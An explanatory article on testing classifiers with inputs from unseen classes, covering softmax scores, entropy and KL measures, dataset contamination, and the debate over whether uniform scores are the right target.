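# Testing Classifiers on Inputs from Unseen Classes: Uniform Scores as the Standard

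## What the test does and how its result is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal or news stories by subject. Its developers choose the classes before training and supply labelled examples of each. These are called the known classes, and K is the number of them. Once in use, the classifier will also receive inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and it still has to produce an answer. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs returns a number for "cat" and a number for "dog" even when the photograph shows a cactus.

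One way to test a classifier is to give it inputs that belong to none of its K known classes and look at how it divides its scores among them. On the strictest reading of the test, the classifier passes if the scores are uniform, with each class receiving 1/K, and fails if one class receives nearly all of the total score. Most real results fall somewhere between, so the choice of measure matters a good deal. The wider research area, out-of-distribution detection, usually has the slightly different aim of telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones by any signal that works.

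### Why the scores always add up to one

Most neural classifiers end in the same two steps. The network computes one raw number per class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax then turns the K logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$ into K scores:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{o_i}}$$

Every softmax score is positive because exponentials are positive, and the scores add up to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. This is true for any input. *Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) describes this as softmax's closed-world assumption that each input belongs to one of the K classes.

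Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. A constant added to every logit cancels from the fraction, so the scores depend only on the differences between logits. In the cactus example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), the cat-dog model returns scores of 0.15 and 0.85. Logits of 10 and 11.73 give those scores, and so do logits of −20 and −18.27. If two very low logits carried any information about the absence of cats and dogs, the scores would not preserve it.

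Scores are uniform only when all K logits are equal, and the ratio between two classes' scores grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the other's score, and a class whose logit is 4.6 higher gets about 100 times the other's score. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give this rapid growth as the reason uniform outputs on unfamiliar inputs are uncommon.

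Other final layers don't require the scores to sum to one. Herta and Voigt's layer assigns each class a fixed point in space and computes the class's score as $e^{-\beta d}$, where d is the distance from the network's output to that point and β is a positive constant. An output far from every point gets a score near zero for every class, and the total can fall well below one. With softmax, the closest equivalent to "none of these" is an even split, which favours no class.

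### The procedure

The test takes five steps.

1. Find inputs from outside the list. Either leave some classes out of the training data and train on the rest, or borrow a dataset with different content.
2. Discard every input that contains a known class.
3. Run each remaining input through the trained classifier and record all K scores, not just the winning label.
4. Compute a measure of spread for each input.
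5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on known-class examples that played no part in training, and compare.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifiers both on classes held out of training and on inputs from other datasets. For text, they trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and kept the other 5 for testing. They did the same with two collections of news stories, holding back 2 of 8 subjects in one and 12 of 52 in the other. For images, they tested a classifier of handwritten digits on, among other things, handwritten characters and printed letters from other datasets. Held-out classes come from the same source as the known ones, so a difference in scores probably reflects content, but this method requires training a classifier specially. Using another dataset works with any trained classifier, though the images may also differ in lighting, resolution or style.

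Studies usually describe this test without naming it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) give the plainest version in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained on digits and tested on letters, trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on everyday objects, and trained on the dogs in ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and tested on its non-dogs. They had no true probabilities to compare against, and stated their standard as follows: "we expect the predictions to be closer to uniform on unseen classes". This standard requires only that predictions be closer to uniform than they are on known classes, which is weaker than requiring them to be uniform. Other papers use the test as a sanity check or to support a modelling assumption, and readers have to recognise it from the set-up.

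Skipping step 2 can ruin the result. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen collections that researchers had been using as out-of-class inputs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A known class appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi. Some of the overlap was visible in the labels. For example, "hayfield" was treated as an unseen class even though ImageNet's classes include "hay". The rest was incidental, and comparing labels would not have revealed it. The Textures collection, for instance, has a category called "striped" whose images often show zebras.

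A classifier that gives a high score to "zebra" on such an image is right, but the test marks it as a failure. This error penalises better classifiers more, because they find background objects that weaker ones miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for one strong detector on Species, over 85% of the apparent failures were images that contained a known class. They concluded that someone has to look at every image, and they looked at 5,879, which became the NINCO test set.

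The field has only partly adopted this. For the smaller tests in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) removed 1,203 overlapping images from one collection and 1,305 from another. They also adopted NINCO for ImageNet, but their ImageNet test still includes a version of SSB-hard, a collection in which Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that 41.6% of the images showed known classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses SSB-hard.

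### Measuring the spread of a score vector

The simplest measure is the top score, the largest of the K scores, which many papers call confidence. It ranges from 1/K, when the scores are uniform, to 1.

Entropy takes all the scores into account. For scores $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and its maximum is $\ln K$. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, which is 1 when the scores are uniform and 0 when one class has a score of 1.

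KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the answer depends on which comes first. Write u for the uniform distribution. The two orders are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \ln\frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\ln K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$$

The KL divergence between the scores and the uniform distribution can be taken in either order, and both versions are zero when the scores are uniform. With the scores first, it equals ln K minus the entropy of the scores, where K is the number of classes, so it can never exceed ln K. With the uniform distribution first, it has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a score falls without limit as that score approaches zero.

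Here are all four measures for K = 4:

| Scores | Top score | Normalised entropy | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 2.08 |

In the middle row, the highest-scoring class gets four times the score of the lowest, yet normalised entropy is still 0.92. Near its maximum, the measure changes little as scores become less uniform, so a value of 0.9 or more is weaker evidence of uniform scores than it sounds. The effect is larger with 1,000 classes, where a classifier that splits its scores evenly over 500 and gives the other 500 zero still has a normalised entropy of 0.90.

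The two KL columns diverge when the classifier is very confident. Changing the last row to 0.9997 for the first class and 0.0001 for each of the others raises KL(p‖u) only from 1.22 to 1.38, close to its maximum of 1.39, but raises KL(u‖p) from 2.08 to 5.52. Readers therefore need to know the order of the arguments when a paper reports "KL from uniform".

With two classes, all of these measures rank inputs identically, because the top score determines the other one. With more classes, they can disagree. The scores (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) are more spread out than (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) if measured by the top score, which is lower in the first set. Normalised entropy reverses the order, at 0.57 for the first set and 0.85 for the second. Both measures are valid, but they treat a tie between two classes differently from a mild preference for one class out of four.

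*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists further variants, including collision entropy, $-\ln \sum_k p_k^2$, which gives more weight to the large scores, and a generalised entropy that counts only the highest few scores when there are many classes. In practice, the choice may matter less than the number of variants suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried KL divergence from uniform in place of the top score and found that the two gave highly correlated detection results. But this finding concerns how well a measure separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and doesn't show how close any given vector is to uniform.

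### What counts as a high score

How close a top score of 0.3 is to uniform depends on the number of classes, K. With four classes, the lowest possible top score is 0.25, so 0.3 is close to the minimum, and normalised entropy must lie between 0.95 and just under 1. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is 0.001, so 0.3 is 300 times the uniform score, and normalised entropy can lie anywhere from 0.19 to 0.79, depending on how the remaining 0.7 is distributed.

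A top score of 0.3 among 1,000 classes is far from uniform, but it can still be low for a particular classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined two ImageNet classifiers for which the usual cut-off, set to accept 95% of known-class images, was a top score of 0.38. A system using that cut-off would reject an image with a top score of 0.3 as unfamiliar. This is the reason for the comparison in step 5.

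The two readings can disagree, because a classifier can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on known ones and still give scores far from uniform. *Quantum-Enhanced Similarity Measures for Polarimetric Materials Classification* (2026) tests a classifier of 23 materials, whose inputs are matrices describing how a surface changes the polarisation of light. The mean top score was 0.727 on randomly generated matrices and 0.815 on held-out samples of the known materials, and the mean normalised entropy was 0.271 and 0.165 respectively. The paper treats this as "the expected behavior of a well-calibrated encoder". The classifier was less confident on random input, as one would hope, but uniform scores over 23 classes would put the top score at 0.043. Researchers often summarise the comparison with the AUROC, which is the chance that a random out-of-class input ranks as more unfamiliar than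 a random known-class one and does not measure how far the scores are from uniform.

### One input at a time, or the average

Suppose a classifier with ten known classes receives ten out-of-class inputs and gives each a score of 1 for a different class. Averaging the ten score vectors gives every class 0.1. The normalised entropy of this average is 1, a perfect result, even though each individual score vector has a normalised entropy of 0, the worst possible. Uniform scores on every input guarantee a uniform average, but the average can also be uniform when the classifier is completely confident on every input.

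Real networks can give confident answers for individual images from an unseen class while spreading those answers almost evenly across the known classes. In *Global Multiclass Classification and Dataset Construction via Heterogeneous Local Experts*, Ahn, Özgür and Pilanci (2020) trained 62 networks, each on a different subset of the ten handwritten digits, and gave every network 1,000 images of each digit missing from its subset. The top scores were often extremely high. For each network and missing digit, they tallied the labels assigned to the images and computed the tally's normalised entropy. It was close to 1, indicating a nearly even spread, in a fair proportion of the cases. They wanted to justify a mathematical model in which a classifier picks at random among its known classes when the true class is absent, and the tally is the right thing to measure for that purpose. But an even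 tally doesn't help somebody who has one image and gets a confident wrong answer, even if the next image would have produced a different one.

The spread must therefore be measured for each input before averaging. Even then, the mean can hide large differences between inputs. According to *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022), a paper on classifiers of user requests, detection by top score assumes that all out-of-class inputs get near-uniform scores, but in practice some get flat scores and others sharp ones. A mean normalised entropy of 0.5 could come from a thousand outputs with entropy near 0.5, or from five hundred uniform outputs and five hundred fully confident ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted histograms instead. For one of the methods they compared, the histogram for unknown classes had a peak near zero entropy, which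 came from letters that the classifier had labelled as digits with great confidence.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks on the same data and average their scores for each input. If the networks are confident in different classes, the average is spread across those classes. This spread is a true result for a single input, because the user receives the averaged vector.

Results also vary between training runs, so a pass or failure from a single run may be partly luck. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports results over five runs from different random starting points, using a classifier trained on ten everyday categories and tested on photographs of house numbers. Under the standard training loss, some runs gave highly confident labels to digits that look like none of the ten categories, and others did not.

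### Near, far and merely altered inputs

Out-of-class inputs vary in how closely they resemble the known classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is a near out-of-class input and a printed letter is a far one. Zhang and colleagues divide their tests into near and far groups. One dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplane, bird and truck. When its categories are the known classes, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery.

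An unseen class can also resemble a training class by accident. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' digit experiment, the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Letters as a group are far from the classes an object classifier is trained on but fairly close to those a digit classifier is trained on, so the distance depends on the classifier as well as the input.

Papers define the boundary between near and far inputs differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, counts inputs as near if only the class is new, and as far if the general appearance has changed as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) takes near inputs from classes held out of the same dataset as the known classes, and far inputs from a different dataset. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), another medical benchmark, most of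 the near inputs differ in appearance too. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) sorts 100 classes into ten groups by how close their names are in meaning to those of the known classes, instead of dividing them into near and far.

Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied to sort by meaning, so they looked at how well existing detectors did on each collection and labeled the hard ones "near". This is a sensible way to grade difficulty, but it makes "near inputs are harder" true by definition, so their ImageNet results are not evidence for that claim.

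An altered example of a known class does not count as an out-of-class input. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct response is a high score for "dog". Uniform scores would be a mistake unless the blur had destroyed the evidence. A change in appearance is called covariate shift, and a change of class is called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. For a street camera, the first bicycle it records is a semantic shift, while nightfall with the same kinds of traffic is a covariate shift.

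Inputs far from the training data usually differ from it in both class and appearance, so the test can't show which difference a classifier is responding to. A classifier that spreads its scores whenever an image looks odd will do well on digits and textures, but it will also spread its scores on a photo of a dog in fog, even if dogs are a known class. One remedy is to test on held-out classes from the same source as the training images, which keeps appearance the same. Zhang and colleagues offer another, which they call full-spectrum detection. They add altered images of known classes to the familiar side of the comparison, so that a classifier gets no credit for reacting to changes such as blur.

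## Arguments for and against uniform scores as the right answer

Measuring how far a classifier's scores lie from 1/K makes sense only if each score should be 1/K, which isn't obvious. The correct label for a cactus is missing from a list of animals and vehicles, so no division of the scores among those classes is correct in the way that "dog" is correct for a dog. There are still three arguments for an even split, though some are stronger than others. The examples below use a classifier whose known classes are dog, cat and truck.

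### Indifference

A photograph of a cactus gives no reason to favour "dog" over "cat" or "truck", so a classifier has no basis for scoring one of them higher. Philosophers call this symmetry argument the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason. If the evidence bears equally on all K classes, swapping the names of two classes does not change the evidence, so it should not change the scores. The only score vector that stays the same under every such swap gives each class 1/K.

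Meinke and Hein (2019) argue in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* that a classifier's scores should be close to uniform far away from the training data, because inputs there typically have no relation to the task. They call this "a simple property every classifier should satisfy".

The argument holds only if the evidence for each class is equal, which is plausible for a cactus or random pixels but false for a wolf. Meinke and Hein limit their general statement to inputs far from the training data, but elsewhere in the paper they also expect close to uniform scores on inputs "from other classes". That wider claim covers wolves, so indifference alone doesn't justify it.

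### The worst case

The second argument treats the scores as a bet. Suppose a classifier gives scores p and the right label turns out to be class k. The log loss, which is the standard training loss for classifiers, is then $-\ln p_k$, so a low score for the right class costs a lot. With uniform scores the loss is $\ln K$ whichever class is right. Any other score vector gives at least one class less than 1/K, because the scores add up to one, and if that class turns out to be right the loss is greater than $\ln K$. Hence

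$$\min_p \max_k \left(-\ln p_k\right) = \ln K,$$

and only uniform scores reach this minimum. With four classes, uniform scores cost 1.39 at worst. The scores (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) can cost 2.30, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) can cost 4.61.

This is a special case of a theorem that Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, present as a game. One player chooses a distribution q to report. An opponent chooses the distribution P that the label really comes from, but has to choose it from an agreed set Γ. If Γ is closed and convex, then under very general conditions

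$$\max_{P \in \Gamma} H(P) = \min_q \max_{P \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_P\left[-\ln q\right],$$

where H is the entropy, and the best q is the member of Γ with the highest entropy. So choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts is the same as protecting oneself against the worst case. If Γ contains every distribution over the K classes, the best q is uniform and both sides equal $\ln K$.

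A smaller Γ gives a different answer. If the player knows that the probability of "truck" is at most 0.1, the distribution with the highest entropy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Its worst expected loss is 0.95, compared with 1.10 for uniform scores. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports uniform scores only when the player knows nothing about the label.

A more basic problem is that every distribution in Γ puts all its probability on the K known classes, so none of them is right for an out-of-class input. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020), which builds classifiers on this principle, states that the maximum entropy bounds the loss only when the true distribution lies in the assumed set, which is impossible here. If "none of these" is added as a possible true label, softmax over K classes still gives it a score of zero. The loss on that label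 is then $-\ln 0$, which is infinite for every score vector, so uniform scores do no better than confident ones. If the classifier can also give a score to "none of these", the best scores under the worst-case argument are not 1/K but 1/(K+1) for each label when any distribution over the K+1 labels is possible, and 1 for "none of these" when the input is known to be out-of-class.

Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should adopt the principle, and they warn that worst-case methods have problems of their own. The argument does hold for a different kind of input, such as a photograph of a dog, cat or truck that is too dark for anyone to tell which it shows. In that case the right label is one of the classifier's classes, and uniform scores limit the worst-case loss.

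### A mixture with random labels

The third argument imagines that somebody has mixed out-of-class inputs into the data and labelled each one by picking a known class at random, with equal chances. Let $p(x|\text{in})$ be how common an input x is among known-class inputs, $p(x|\text{out})$ how common it is among out-of-class inputs, and $p(\text{in})$ and $p(\text{out})$ the overall shares of the two groups. The probability that x comes from the known classes is then

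$$r(x) = \frac{p(x|\text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x|\text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x|\text{out})\,p(\text{out})}.$$

Among inputs that look like x, a share r(x) has real labels, distributed as $p(y|x)$, and the rest has random ones. The overall share of label y is

$$r(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}.$$

Expected log loss is lowest when the scores match the actual shares, so this formula is also the best prediction. It equals the ordinary prediction when r(x) = 1 and is uniform when r(x) = 0.

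If known and out-of-class inputs are equally common overall, and images like a particular photograph of a wolf are four times as common among out-of-class inputs as among known ones, then r(x) = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for that photograph. If 90% of the known-class images that look like it are dogs, 8% are cats and 2% are trucks, the best score for "dog" is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8/3 = 0.447. The same calculation gives 0.283 for "cat" and 0.271 for "truck". If out-of-class inputs were instead nine times as common as known ones overall, r(x) would fall to 0.027 and the score for "dog" to 0.35.

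Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that this formula describes the ideal result of outlier training, in which developers add out-of-class inputs to the training data and set uniform scores as their target. Developers don't have to draw random labels for these inputs because, as Meinke and Hein point out, averaging the loss over all K labels has the same expected value and less noise.

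The mathematics is sound, but it yields uniform scores only because it assumes uniform labels for inputs outside the classes. Meinke and Hein concede that it may seem strange to speak of a label distribution for such inputs, and they set it to 1/K because they want uniform confidence there. With another choice of labels, the formula becomes $r(x)p(y|x) + (1 - r(x))q(y|x)$, where q is the label distribution for out-of-class inputs. If annotators had to give every wolf the nearest known label, the best score for "dog" in the example would be 0.98 instead of 0.45, for the same image and the same r(x). The formula determines how the scores should move from p to q as an input becomes less familiar, but it doesn't determine what q should be.

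One practical merit of a uniform q is that it lowers the classifier's confidence without changing which class it chooses. Every score shrinks by the same factor and gains the same constant, so the order of the scores stays the same.

### A wolf is evidence for "dog"

A wolf looks like a dog and nothing like a truck. If scores should follow the evidence, a classifier shown a wolf should score "dog" above "truck", and equal scores discard correct information about that resemblance. *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021) applies this reasoning to a network trained to tell dogs from cars, which should favour "dog" when shown a cat. The paper also tests the network by this standard, using images from five ImageNet classes that were absent from the training data, each relabelled with the most similar training class. Perfectly uniform scores would give no top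 class to compare with those labels.

Trained networks do learn such relations. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult found that related classes often get high values together in the raw outputs of an ImageNet network. An image of a hammerhead shark also produced high values for the great white shark, other large fish and whales, but not for dogs or baseballs. Bendale and Boult read the outputs as a description of which classes are related, rather than as independent estimates.

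Leaning towards one class can even be correct for the problem the classifier learned to solve. *Latent Cognizance* (Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul, 2021) interprets a softmax score as the probability of a class given the input and the condition that the input belongs to some known class. That condition is false for an out-of-class input, but the probability can still be well defined. The paper constructs an example in which this probability can be calculated. Each of four classes is a round cloud of points in the plane, with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, and a small network trains on three of them. The known clouds are equally common and are centred at (0, 0), (9, 6) and (0, 12). The unseen cloud is centred at (4.5, 6).

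At that fourth centre, the second known cloud is 4.5 units away and the other two are 7.5 units away. Ignoring the rounding of the data to whole numbers, the correct conditional scores there are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. In one of the paper's scenarios, the unseen class makes up 70% of all points, so about 94% of the points there belong to it. A classifier that has learned the known classes perfectly would give the second one a score of 0.79 and would clearly fail a test for uniform scores.

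Some researchers have gone further and rewarded classifiers that consistently liken an unseen class to the same known classes. Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) proposed a test called Raw Zero-Shot in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, and Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022) revised it in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*. The test removes one class from a dataset, trains a classifier on the rest, records its scores on every image of the missing class, and repeats this for each class. In their example, a good network might describe a giant panda as roughly 60% bear and 39% zebra, and it should give all pandas about the same mixture.

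One of the two measures is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the individual score vectors and their average, so lower values mean more consistent scores. On CIFAR-10, a capsule network, which differs in design from the usual image networks, had the lowest value, 0.43, while seven other networks ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. For comparison, a classifier that gave a score of 1 to one class on half the images and to another class on the other half would get 0.71.

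This measure doesn't count against uniform scores. A classifier that gave every class a score of 1/K on every input would have no variation, so it would get a perfect 0. So would a classifier that labeled every panda a truck with a score of 1. Consistency is therefore a separate requirement from sensible resemblance.

The other measure does require scores to reflect resemblance between classes. It adds up the scores for all images of the missing class and compares the totals with those of a second classifier trained on every class. Before the comparison, the researchers drop the second classifier's score for the true class and rescale the rest. Uniform scores do badly whenever these rescaled scores are uneven. But the rescaled scores are only assumed to reflect the true resemblance, and adding up scores before comparing them hides differences between images, just as averaging does. The values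 also changed a great deal between the two versions, from 386 to 97 for the capsule network and from 660 to 417 for the worst network. The ranking of the networks stayed much the same and probably deserves more weight than the values themselves.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, also look for consistency. They showed two ImageNet networks 100 pictures of microscope slides and 100 of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. The networks gave the pictures many unrelated labels, and their internal activity varied much more from picture to picture than it did for cats, dogs or cars. Ponde and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks have no coherent representation of either concept. Ahn and colleagues found a similar scatter of labels for missing digits but welcomed it as confirmation,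 because their mathematical model required it. How researchers judge the scatter thus depends on what they want the scores to mean.

Defenders of uniform scores can reply that "resembles a dog" and "is a dog" are different claims, and that users read a score as the second. A score of 0.9 for "dog" describes a wolf's appearance well but is a bad estimate of the chance that it is a dog. That reply justifies a low score for "dog", but not giving "truck" the same score. The mixture formula offers a better compromise. Its scores for the wolf, (0.447, 0.283, 0.271), have a normalised entropy of 0.97 and still put "dog" first. So the objection rules out exactly equal scores as the standard for near inputs, but not a standard that requires widely spread scores.

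### When the known classes are not equally common

If some known classes are more common than others, an input that gives no evidence about its class should get scores equal to the class frequencies, not 1/K. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an input is proportional to the frequency of the class multiplied by the probability of seeing that input within the class. If the input is equally probable in every class, the second factor cancels and the class frequencies remain. A classifier trained on 80% trucks, 10% dogs and 10% cats should then give 0.8 to truck and 0.1 each to dog and cat. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) acknowledges that out-of-distribution research commonly assumes equal frequencies and that the assumption may fail in practice. Its own method started from that assumption and needed an extension to handle unequal classes.

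The worst-case argument can't settle whether uniform scores are the right answer, because its result depends on how loss is measured. Mazuelas and colleagues list a version of log loss that compares each score with a reference distribution $p_0$, $\ln\left(p_0(y)/p(y)\right)$. If $p_0$ is the class frequencies, a classifier whose scores equal those frequencies has zero loss whichever class is right. Any other score vector gives some class a score below its frequency, and has a positive loss if that class is right. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore leads to the class frequencies instead of uniform scores.

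Some evidence suggests that class frequencies in the training data influence real detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that when a detector mistook out-of-class inputs for familiar ones, the classes predicted for those inputs depended on the training frequencies. For inputs that the detector caught, the predictions were nearly even across classes. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors that rely on the spread of the scores catch flat score vectors by design.

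This objection has a fairly strong reply. Class frequencies describe inputs from the known classes, and a cactus isn't one of them, so the fact that 80% of the training images are trucks is no reason to think a cactus is a truck. Using frequencies as scores would also give the cactus a top score of 0.8, which most users would take to mean that the classifier had recognized it. In the mixture example, replacing the random labels with labels drawn from these frequencies would give the wolf 0.26 for "dog" and 0.64 for "truck". "Truck" would score higher because trucks are common in the training data, even though the wolf looks nothing like one.

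In *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) observed in several tasks that the extra inputs used for outlier training fall unevenly across the known classes. Their method penalises inputs that fall in over-represented classes more heavily, to correct the imbalance rather than adopt it as the target.

When the training data are unbalanced, the test also needs to compare the scores with the class frequencies. If a classifier's scores for a picture of a cactus match those frequencies, it isn't using the picture, which is a different fault from classifying the cactus as a truck. Distance from uniform can't distinguish these faults, but distance from the class frequencies can.

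### Splitting a class

Suppose the developers replace "dog" with "poodle" and "beagle". Uniform scores now give each breed 1/4, so the total for dogs rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the cactus hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about it.

Uniform scores share an old difficulty with the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so uniform scores on a photograph of a house number put 0.6 on animals and 0.4 on vehicles. A system that adds up the scores to decide between "animal" and "vehicle" would choose "animal" only because the dataset has more animal classes.

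Splitting the score by group first, so that dogs get 1/3 and each breed gets 1/6, still requires someone to choose the groups. They could treat dogs, cats and trucks as three groups, or animals and vehicles as two. Class frequencies work better here. If dogs make up a third of the training data, their total score stays at 1/3 however many breeds the developers name.

The best defence of uniform scores is to treat them only as a signal that the classifier favours no label on this particular list, not as an estimate of the probability of dogs in the world. Under this interpretation, splitting a class does no harm as long as nobody adds the scores up. The indifference argument then justifies a convention rather than a belief about the input.

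### Ties and unfamiliar inputs look alike

In a two-class problem, scores of (0.5, 0.5) can mean that the input certainly belongs to one of the two classes and is equally likely to be either, or that it belongs to neither. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, illustrate the difference with a classifier of cows and camels, which may receive a photograph of one of the animals that is too blurry to identify, or a photograph of a screwdriver. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, object that flat scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters because a sharper photograph would settle the first case, while the second might call for new training data or a person to look at the image.

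The objection is somewhat weaker when there are many classes. Most ties involve only a few candidates, and a two-way tie among 1,000 classes has a normalised entropy of only 0.10, compared with 1 for uniform scores. The objection remains serious for short lists of classes, and for images so poor that they could show any class on the list.

Another reply is to look at a second signal, such as disagreement between networks. When networks are averaged, as in the work of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, a result of (0.5, 0.5) can come from networks that all give (0.5, 0.5), or from an even split between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Agreement suggests a tie, and disagreement suggests unfamiliarity. Disagreement can be measured as the entropy of the averaged scores minus the average entropy of the individual networks' scores, which is 0 in the first case and ln 2 in the second.

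*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) uses a different signal, the size of the network's internal feature vector for an input. Inputs from unseen classes generally produce smaller vectors and more spread-out scores, and the paper's training method strengthens both tendencies while requiring a minimum vector size for known-class inputs. An ambiguous dog and a cactus should then both have spread-out scores, but the dog's vector should be large and the cactus's small. Both replies may work well, but each needs something besides the K scores, which don't separate the two cases on their own.

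### What other kinds of output would look like

Several of these difficulties come from requiring the scores over K classes to add up to one. Three other designs remove or supplement that rule. The first gives each class, such as dog, cat or truck, an independent yes/no score. The second adds a reject class, which is an extra output for "none of these". In the third, which Malinin and Gales proposed, the network produces a distribution over score vectors.

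The table shows the ideal output of each design for three inputs: a photograph from a known class that is too dark to identify, with r(x) = 1; a cactus, with r(x) = 0; and the wolf from the earlier example, with r(x) = 0.2. The scores are in the order dog, cat, truck. The last row gives the parameters of a distribution, explained below, instead of scores.

| Output | Dark photograph | Cactus | Wolf |
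|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a uniform fallback | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.45, 0.28, 0.27) |
| Separate yes/no scores | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.18, 0.02, 0.00) |
| Softmax with a reject class | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), none 0 | (0, 0, 0), none 1 | (0.18, 0.02, 0.00), none 0.80 |
| Distribution over score vectors | (100, 100, 100) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Only the first design gives the dark photograph and the cactus the same output. Separate yes/no scores distinguish them because all three can fall to zero together, much as they can in Herta and Voigt's distance-based layer. They also still reflect the wolf's resemblance to a dog, and splitting "dog" into breeds doesn't change the result for the cactus, because both breeds get zero. But if the "no" examples for "dog" in the training data are only cats and trucks, the data doesn't determine the answer for a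 cactus. The classifier may then fail to produce the ideal result of all scores near zero, just as it may fail to produce uniform scores.

A reject class holds the same information but gives the missing share its own score. In the same 2022 paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues derive its ideal output as $r(x)p(y|x)$ for each known class and $1 - r(x)$ for the reject class. The reject score is exactly what one needs to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, at least if the out-of-class inputs in use resemble those in training. That condition is hard to meet because, as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train on examples of everything a classifier might encounter.

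Bendale and Boult try to avoid this with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that needs no out-of-class training data. It measures how far an input's raw outputs are from the average for each of the most likely classes, compares that distance with the largest distances among correctly classified training examples, and moves part of the score to "unknown" if the input is too far away. For a photograph of a fish outside the training classes, the score for "hammerhead" dropped from 0.25 under softmax to 0.10. For a photograph of rocks, the score for "baseball" rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17. Bendale and Boult also expect trouble with an unknown species of shark, because its outputs may be too similar to those of the known sharks, so they keep a threshold on uncertainty for such cases.

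Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object to systems that either reject an input completely or not at all, because such a system can never be partly sure. They want scores that can express doubt about which known class an input belongs to and doubt about whether it belongs to any of them. If the known classes are cows and camels and the third score is for a reject class, (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) is a near tie between cow and camel, while (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) means the input is probably neither. To learn the third score without out-of-class data, they take the 5% of held-out known-class examples that look least familiar and relabel them as rejects. The drawback is that the classifier learns the reject class from unusual cows and camels and has to generalise from those to unrelated objects such as screwdrivers.

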